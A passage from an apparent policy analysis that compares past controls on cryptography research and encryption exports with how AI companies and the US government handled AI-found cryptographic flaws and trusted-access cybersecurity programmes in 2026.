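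## Precedents in cryptography and software security

Mathematicians faced arguments about dangerous knowledge later than physicists and biologists did. Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that physicists lost their freedom from government control at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and biologists lost theirs with the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA. Mathematicians kept theirs until the US National Security Agency (NSA) took an interest in their work on codes.

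Cryptography is dual-use in an unusually direct way because the same code can protect a bank's customers or a hostile army's orders. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, so a published discovery can help with one of these jobs and hinder the other.

### The NSA and the universities

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how to avoid this with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient can unlock it. The next year, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the factors of a large number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes a little longer. When each factor has about 300 digits, nobody has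 published a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society IEEE that presenting cryptography research at a conference could break arms export law. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes the warning as unofficial. Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal. Still, according to *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), Hellman took the lawyer's advice and gave the talks in place of two graduate students, who would have found it harder to withstand a long court case.

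The government also put official pressure on researchers. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the patent office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret from everyone except federal agents, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The university protested, and officials lifted the order within months. In 1980 the NSA also sought to fund some research proposals that mathematicians had sent to a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation. Researchers feared that NSA money would come with secrecy requirements.

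#### Voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted authority over cryptography similar to the government's authority over atomic weapons data. He also wanted to avoid more fights with universities, so he asked the American Council on Education, which represents them, to bring them together with the NSA. The council's Public Cryptography Study Group first met in 1980. Most of its members, including Hellman and Davida, came from universities and scientific societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part.

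The group considered compulsory review but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary scheme. Denning (1981), in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, published the plan for computer scientists to read. It had four steps:

1. The NSA would tell researchers and journals which topics worried it, and ask authors to send it papers on those topics before publication.
2. Its staff would read each paper promptly. If they wanted changes or a delay, they would explain why, as far as secrecy allowed.
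3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names put forward by the president of the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The committee would give its opinion, but the author could publish anyway.

Davida, the only dissenter, argued that restraint would damage the civilian research that protects banks and ordinary people, and that the NSA should keep its lead by doing better work than everyone else. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, supported his point about civilians. It held that soldiers and diplomats were no longer the only people with a major need for high-quality cryptography, citing electronic money transfers and confidential records.

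#### What happened to the papers

Some authors sent their papers to the NSA for voluntary review, and others ignored the scheme. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article, judged that the scheme had failed and called for legislation, but Congress never made review compulsory. A National Academies panel concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security.

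In 1987 the US patent office issued a secrecy order on a method of proving identity invented by three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA. The order would have required them to treat the method as an American secret, although they had already lectured on it. Officials soon withdrew the order.

In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students Hellman had spoken for in 1977, and decided not to publish it after the agency objected. Xerox's cooperation did not keep the paper private, because someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. MDWiki's *George Davida* quotes Davida's complaint that year that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

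Nobody outside the government can tell whether the scheme prevented any harm, because a paper that authors suppressed would be hard to find. It was still fairer than a secrecy order, because the procedure was public, authors could expect to be given reasons, and the NSA's appointees were a minority on the appeal committee.

### Export controls on encryption

Export law gave the government a stronger tool. American rules classed most encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992, officials quickly approved some products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

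Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a computer that tests a million keys a second would take to try them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | About 2,300 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

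Netscape made a version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

#### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the First Amendment stops the government from requiring permission to publish it.

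A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security required it, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court.

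The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case left no binding precedent. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

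It is uncertain whether this reasoning would protect the publication of an AI model's weights. Nobody can read a file of billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and the 1999 majority stressed that it was not protecting all software. A court might well protect a paper on how to train a model but not the trained model. Still, an AI licensing law could avoid the faults the judges found by setting specific grounds for refusal and a deadline for decisions, and by letting developers appeal.

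#### Whether the knowledge was already abroad

In January 2000 the U.S. government began letting companies sell ordinary encryption products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single review. It also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials.

By 1999, knowledge of encryption had spread outside the United States. A George Washington University study that year counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Supporters of PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, had printed its source code in books, which US export rules did not cover, and scanned the pages in Europe. In 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design for its new encryption standard, AES.

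Export controls on encryption could not last because the knowledge also existed abroad, but they probably gave the NSA several years of easier eavesdropping. Although a careful criminal could download PGP, most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. The controls also left foreign bank customers with weaker protection. American companies wanted the sales they were losing, and this commercial pressure may have done as much to end the controls as foreign competition or Bernstein's lawsuit.

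Some of the harm from the export rules came much later. In 2015, researchers found that they could trick modern browsers into using weak encryption that programmers had originally added to satisfy the rules. Many websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

This history suggests that export controls on AI can slow the spread of products from a few large suppliers much better than they can contain knowledge. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a hosted model is easier to control than a browser was, but published weights are harder to control, as PGP was.

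### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

After European companies sold spyware to governments that spied on dissidents, the roughly 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, agreed in 2013 to control exports connected with "intrusion software". They defined this roughly as software that gets past a computer's defences and then takes data or makes the computer follow outside instructions.

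The drafters tried to avoid burdening security researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They instead restricted the systems used to create and operate it and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

The control on knowledge caused much of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router. To prove that the flaw is real, the researcher writes a short program that gets past the router's defences and runs a harmless command. The program fits the definition of intrusion software, so explaining to the company how it works could require an export licence. Posting the explanation online would not, because the rules exempted public information. The control therefore made it easier to publish the explanation, where attackers could read it, than to warn the manufacturer first.

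In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry out the agreement and gave people 60 days to comment. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences, since its staff discuss flaws with each other across borders. Officials abandoned the draft after receiving more than 200 comments, most of them critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the control was difficult to comply with.

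The United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. This time its delegation included technical experts such as Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's programme to reward people who report flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion tools. The American rule followed in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

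The episode shows the value of technical advice, but it is weaker evidence that industry must share the drafting, because an ordinary consultation caught the mistake in the United States before any American rule took effect. The most useful advice also came from people the drafters had never meant to restrict. Someone writing a control on AI models that find software flaws would do well to consult the programmers who fix those flaws, as well as the companies that sell the models.

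### Coordinated disclosure

The exchanges that the 2017 revision protected follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It has three stages:

1. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker.
2. The maker repairs it while the finder keeps quiet, usually until an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days.
3. The maker releases the repair and the finder publishes the details, so that others can check the repair and learn from the mistake. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

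The deadline matters because a maker that faces no publication date may never fix the flaw. But secrecy becomes harder to keep as more people have to know. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He told the main suppliers in secret, and they released fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw in August, but other researchers worked it out and the details leaked within two weeks of the release. By then, many organisations had installed the fix.

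Governments don't always report the software flaws they find. The NSA exploited one in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole the tool it used. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, an attack called WannaCry used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. An agency that breaks into foreign computers has a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired, so an AI rule that sends every discovery to the NSA first would also need to require the agency to warn the people at risk.

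#### When an AI model finds flaws in bulk

A 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws works only if programmers can repair them in that time. If an AI model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a program and the program's developers can repair 200 a month, 400 will remain after three months. Publishing those flaws would help attackers, but keeping them secret is safe only if nobody else finds them.

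That used to be a fairly good bet. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, other people would find about 23 of the 400. An attacker with a similar AI model that found half of them would have 200, and would need only one.

Coordinated disclosure therefore supports giving the model first to people who can repair widely used software, with a set date for wider release. A developer could postpone that date for the most dangerous flaws. It should measure progress by the repairs users have installed, because a long list of discoveries can make a programme look successful while the number of unrepaired flaws grows. The developer could also pay programmers to write and test repairs for volunteer-run projects.

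In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic could publish its first big results in cryptography because they did not threaten any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a deliberately shortened version of AES.

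Later discoveries were more sensitive. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had independently discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there from the start. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

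According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the findings do not break RSA-2048, the common version of RSA with factors of about 300 digits each. They also do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics that cryptographers chose to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

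The public had learned of the problem three days earlier, when the NSA (2026) reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. It urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the move to post-quantum methods. According to the release, late repairs are worse here than for most software because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, and a new algorithm can't protect a message they have already copied. Some devices also check their built-in software with cryptography that is hard to change, so owners may have to replace the hardware.

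#### Confirmation and confusion

On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The centre kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems.

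Withholding the details left the public to guess what the warnings meant. Two days before the NSA's release, Anthropic had published a separate, impractical attack on some post-quantum encryption, and many people confused the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement helped by saying plainly that the discoveries were unrelated, but the companies and the government could have prepared it before the first warning.

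#### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The joint statement does not mention a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling officials since the summer that they were progressing faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article also reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

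Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Google has paused as well, and that the NSA is considering stricter measures. These include requiring government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and giving the NSA the first look at any significant finding. Reuters' sources did not say how the agency would enforce this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when".

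Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies but opposes slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research would leave them less sure which systems are safe. And no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

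The timing also supports Goldwasser's view. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal moment, because the world was already choosing and installing new ones. Finding a weakness in a new standard is much less disruptive before billions of devices use it.

The fear of theft is still reasonable, because once someone works out an attack, it can be stolen. A short pause to secure the laboratories could therefore be worth the delay, but a long one is harder to justify. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If those estimates hold for cryptography, which nobody has shown, the pause has already used up most of the lead. Confining the work to a small, well-guarded team would reduce the risk of theft and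 let the search for weaknesses continue.

#### Who can check the findings

In 1981 the NSA asked to see papers that were about to be published, whereas the 2026 discoveries began inside companies that had no plan to publish them and whose models no university could use.

| | 1981 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the discoveries | Mostly university researchers | AI companies with unreleased models |
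| What the NSA asks for | Papers before publication | Reportedly a pause, and perhaps the first look at findings |
| Can outsiders read the procedure? | Yes | No |
| Who hears an appeal | A committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| Who can check a result | Any specialist, once the author publishes | The companies and a few governments |

Britain's confirmation provides some assurance, because its experts could have found a mistake. But they work closely with the NSA, and university cryptographers have had no chance to check for themselves. Checking may also require specialists. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, since anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers the key. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. Even a computer-checked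 proof helps only if a human expert confirms that it proves the right statement.

The US government has let outsiders check secret cryptography before. In April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary scheme to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen (USACM 1994). The scheme relied on the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher. Five outside experts examined the cipher and found no serious weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw in another part of the system. To decrypt a call, investigators needed data that the chip attached to it, but only a 16-bit checksum protected those data. The checksum had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake data until some passed, and then make calls that investigators could not decrypt.

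A few experts with security clearances could therefore check the December findings, but they might miss problems outside the question they were given. They would also need to be free to disagree with the NSA, and an appeal committee like the one from 1981 could protect that freedom. Foreign specialists are harder to include because, according to one of Reuters' sources, some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as Shamir nearly did in 1987.

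The government could also set a date for naming the affected algorithms, even if it kept the methods secret for longer. Naming them now might tell attackers where to look. But other laboratories may find the same weaknesses, and an organisation with thousands of old devices needs to know which ones to replace first.

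## Choosing who counts as trusted

A company that wants to give defenders a head start must first decide who counts as a defender. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made this decision through trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Anthropic began by picking a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI mostly let people apply and prove who they were. By the autumn the two companies' rules had become fairly similar.

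### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April so that defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

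Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. A scan using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750, which is trivial for Apple but a lot for a volunteer. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, and volunteer maintainers could ask for access through a separate scheme.

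Most other organisations had no formal way to apply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, an official told The Wall Street Journal in April that the White House opposed letting in 120 organisations because of the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power at Anthropic. The shortage affects admissions because even a safe applicant may take capacity from someone who needs it more.

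On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

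In October Anthropic expanded an existing scheme for security professionals, adding its Mythos models and replacing a single level of access with three tiers. It announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks and checking for flaws. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
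- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, and they need background checks and evidence of their skill.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and payments between banks. An organisation can enrol up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

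All three tiers include the latest Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now apply for access to a kind of model that about 50 organisations had in April. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place, which is sensible because skill at defending a network is weak evidence of whether someone should get help with biological viruses.

### OpenAI's programmes

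OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and announced in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, that the company can increasingly automate. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it gave its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, who had to apply separately. Willison (2026) doubted that OpenAI's approach differed much from Anthropic's.

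OpenAI kept that division as its models improved. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) recommended the general model for most defenders and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks. By August, OpenAI was calling the two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

The gap between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95% of them, while the general model completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. This supports Willison's doubt, because users who have passed only the basic checks get almost no help with the most sensitive requests. It doesn't mean that Blue is useless for ordinary defence, since OpenAI deliberately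 chose requests that are hard to get a model to answer.

#### A restricted model for biology

OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug research. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the model's first customers. In April, only approved business customers in the United States could use the model, but access was extended to eligible organisations worldwide from September.

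The admission rules are more detailed than the cybersecurity rules about how an organisation runs itself. OpenAI's *Request access* calls for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and secure systems. The person who applies must show government ID.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, access now has two tiers. The Research tier includes the newest model, while the Discovery tier offers an older one for everyday work under stricter monitoring. The table compares the main rules in late 2026.

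| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations and individuals | Organisations, with a separate plan for US university laboratories |
| Main grounds | Identity, a description of the security work, and evidence of skill for higher tiers | Identity and a legal promise to do only authorised work | Public benefit, good governance and secure systems |
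| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps data to look for misuse, but exempts some customers | OpenAI monitors use, and individuals need hardware security keys | OpenAI monitors use, more strictly in the Discovery tier |
| Price | A paid account, with extra charges for Mythos on the cheapest plan | Commercial prices, with discounts and subsidies for some defenders | Published prices since October, and free places for approved US university laboratories |

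### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first six weeks, according to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

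Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed, but it did publish figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
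| Anthropic or its partners reported it to the maintainers | About 530 |
| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

Up to 175 of the reported flaws had not been checked first, because some maintainers preferred to see them immediately. About 14% of all reported flaws had been fixed. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes. But some maintainers had also asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

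OpenAI's scheme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, pays security experts to check findings and prepare repairs. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, by November the scheme had found 1,885 possible issues in 65 projects and produced 661 repairs. Maintainers had accepted 458 of these repairs, equivalent to about 24% of the possible issues. This figure can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 14%, because OpenAI had more time and counted issues of every severity. Maintainers accepted more than two-thirds of the repairs, which suggests they find finished repairs more useful than longer lists of flaws.

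Publicly available models were also useful. Anthropic's business customers repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. Neither company has shown how much safer the restricted programmes made anyone, because that would require knowing what defenders would have found and fixed without those programmes.

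Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release, despite the tight admission rules. The group reportedly included a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors and had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic was investigating the report.

### Five grounds for access

A programme that can't admit everyone needs reasons for choosing one applicant over another. There are five main ones:

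- **Need** is how much worse off the applicant, or the people who depend on it, would be without the model. Someone whose problem a public model can solve has little need.
- **Ability to use it well** is the capacity to turn the model's answers into repairs or discoveries.
- **Low risk of misuse** covers an applicant's security as well as its intentions, since a thief can use an honest organisation's account.
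- **Public benefit** is what people outside the organisation gain.
- **Equal treatment** means that applicants who are alike in the relevant ways get the same answer.

Need, ability and risk of misuse each work poorly as the only ground for deciding whom to trust. Selecting by need would admit almost everyone with a computer network, since almost all of them need better security. Selecting by ability favours organisations that already have money and staff. Risk of misuse is hard to measure, because an attacker who has never been caught also has a clean record.

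Anthropic's figure of 100 million people is a test of public benefit. It makes sense when places are scarce, but a hospital with 30,000 patients could never pass it, however badly it needed help. Equal treatment doesn't determine how many applicants a company should admit, since refusing them all would also be equal treatment.

The table applies the first four grounds to six applicants. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical case.

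| Applicant | Need | Ability | Risk of misuse | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Moderate, as it can afford other tools | High | Low, but with many employees to watch | High |
| Rural hospital | High | Low | Honest staff, but often weak account security | High locally |
| Volunteer who maintains widely used software | High | High, but with little time | Hard to check | Potentially very high |
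| University laboratory | Depends on the project | High | Students come and go | High if it publishes |
| Allied government | High | High | It may use flaws for spying | High, if it reports the flaws it finds |
| Foreign employee of an approved company | Same as colleagues | Same as colleagues | Same, unless there is specific evidence | Same as colleagues |

#### The bank and the hospital

The bank ranks higher on ability and low risk, while the hospital ranks higher on need. Admitting the hospital on need alone might achieve little, because it probably buys its software from other companies and can't repair it. A hospital with one technician could do little with a list of 300 flaws in a scanner's software. Giving access to the scanner's manufacturer would protect the hospital better.

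But a programme can supply the skills an applicant lacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a pilot that gives public bodies and water systems training and practical help along with access. OpenAI runs it with a centre that shares warnings about attacks among thousands of American public organisations, including hospitals. If the pilot works, programmes would have reason to help applicants who lack skill rather than refuse them.

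#### The volunteer and the laboratory

The public-benefit case for trusting the volunteer is strong, because one developer on a widely used open-source project may protect more people than a bank's whole security department. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of such projects, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

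The same volunteer may work alone on a personal computer, with no employer to run a background check or notice odd behaviour. Anthropic's compromise is to admit individuals only to its lowest tier. That seems about right for most maintainers, who mainly need to find and fix flaws in their own code and seldom have to practise attacking other people's.

In a university laboratory, the professor is easier to check than a team that changes every year. OpenAI approves each laboratory separately, so a university email address is not enough. Its academic plan is also limited to US universities, so a similar laboratory in Canada would have to apply under an Enterprise or Business agreement. This difference is hard to reconcile with equal treatment unless the location changes the risk.

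#### The allied government

An allied government can have excellent security and honest officials and still want the model for breaking into other countries' computers. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years, and an ally's intelligence agency might do the same with flaws that Mythos found. That could be legal in the ally's country and still leave other users of the software exposed. A company could reduce the problem by giving access to the agency that defends public networks and requiring it to report flaws to the software's makers.

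### What vetting can and can't do

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a hypothetical programme, and 10 of them are malicious. The programme's checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | 99,990 |
| Rejected | 9 | About 5,000 |
| Admitted | 1 | About 94,990 |

Screening admits one attacker and rejects about 5,000 legitimate users. Only about one in 560 rejected applicants is malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

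Making the checks stricter may not help much. If new checks stopped 99% of attackers but rejected 20% of legitimate users, an average of 0.1 attackers would get in and about 20,000 legitimate users would be shut out. The change would keep out 0.9 more attackers but wrongly reject 15,000 more users. It would be worthwhile only if letting in one attacker did about 17,000 times as much harm as shutting out one legitimate user. An attacker who disabled a power grid might do that much harm, but one who stole some credit card numbers probably wouldn't, especially if some of the excluded users would have prevented similar thefts.

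An average error rate can hide unfairness. Suppose a programme's checks wrongly rejected 5,000 of about 100,000 legitimate applicants. If 90,000 of the applicants worked for companies and 1% of that group were rejected, they would account for only 900 of the rejections. The other 4,100 could all be among the roughly 10,000 people who applied alone, a rejection rate of about 41%. A programme should therefore publish its rejection rates for different kinds of applicant.

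Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps both honest people and attackers. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of passing the checks on each attempt, five attempts would give them about a 41% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁵). The real chance should be lower if reviewers link each new application to the earlier ones, because they can then remember any forged documents.

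#### After admission

Monitoring is necessary because vetting covers a person only at one moment. An employee can become dishonest later, as the discussion of pathogen laboratories showed, and a thief can steal an approved account. The people who reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission had not fooled an admissions reviewer, so better application forms would not have stopped them.

Suppose the one attacker in the example finds a usable flaw every day. The attacker will have found two flaws if monitoring catches them after two days, and about 60 if it takes two months. Detecting attackers quickly can therefore matter as much as reducing the chance of admitting them.

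Detecting misuse is difficult because an authorised tester and an attacker may ask for the same program. A reviewer has to know whose system the program will attack and whether the owner agreed. Anthropic requires organisations' own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. A reviewer can check for this confirmation, though a dishonest user can lie about having approval.

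Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic normally requires users in its programme to let it keep their data, but organisations that already have an exemption can still refuse. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its most permissive models where it could not see how customers used them. OpenAI's caution is easier to defend for models with few safeguards, unless the customer has its own independent monitoring.

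### Published criteria

Executive Order 14409 lets the government work with companies to choose "trusted partners" but sets no public criteria for them. Mingyan Liu's Federation of American Scientists proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish "function-based" criteria after consulting the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. In principle, such criteria would depend on the work an organisation does, such as running a water system, rather than on its size or connections.

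Liu's central point, that nobody can properly assess whether an applicant is eligible without criteria, is hard to dispute. A small electricity company can't tell whether to apply, and a rejected one can't show that officials made a mistake. Published criteria would also reduce the value of lobbying.

Companies can publish fairly detailed criteria, as Anthropic does for Red Team Access. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify with any one of several kinds of evidence, including a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has none of these can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, describes its services publicly and has done recent work. These alternatives make it easier for small, capable firms to qualify.

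The rules are stricter for a company's own testing team, which needs evidence such as the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for a year. Large companies can produce all of these more easily, so public criteria can still favour them.

Attackers can also read published criteria and learn which documents to forge. Reviewers can limit forgery by relying on evidence they can check at its source. Anthropic, for instance, prefers a link to a public register over a screenshot. Officials could also publish the criteria but keep the methods for detecting fraud secret.

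Function-based criteria have two other weaknesses. An organisation can do vital work and still have poor security, so officials would need a separate security test. A list of vital functions could also leave out people those functions depend on, such as a volunteer who maintains the software in a water pump but does not run a water system. The criteria should cover suppliers and maintainers as well. They should also explain how officials will choose if more applicants qualify than the developer can serve.

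### The complaint that large firms come first

Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies. Early access could give them a commercial advantage as well as safer software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their engineers used Mythos, the best tool available, while smaller rivals without access had to compete with them.

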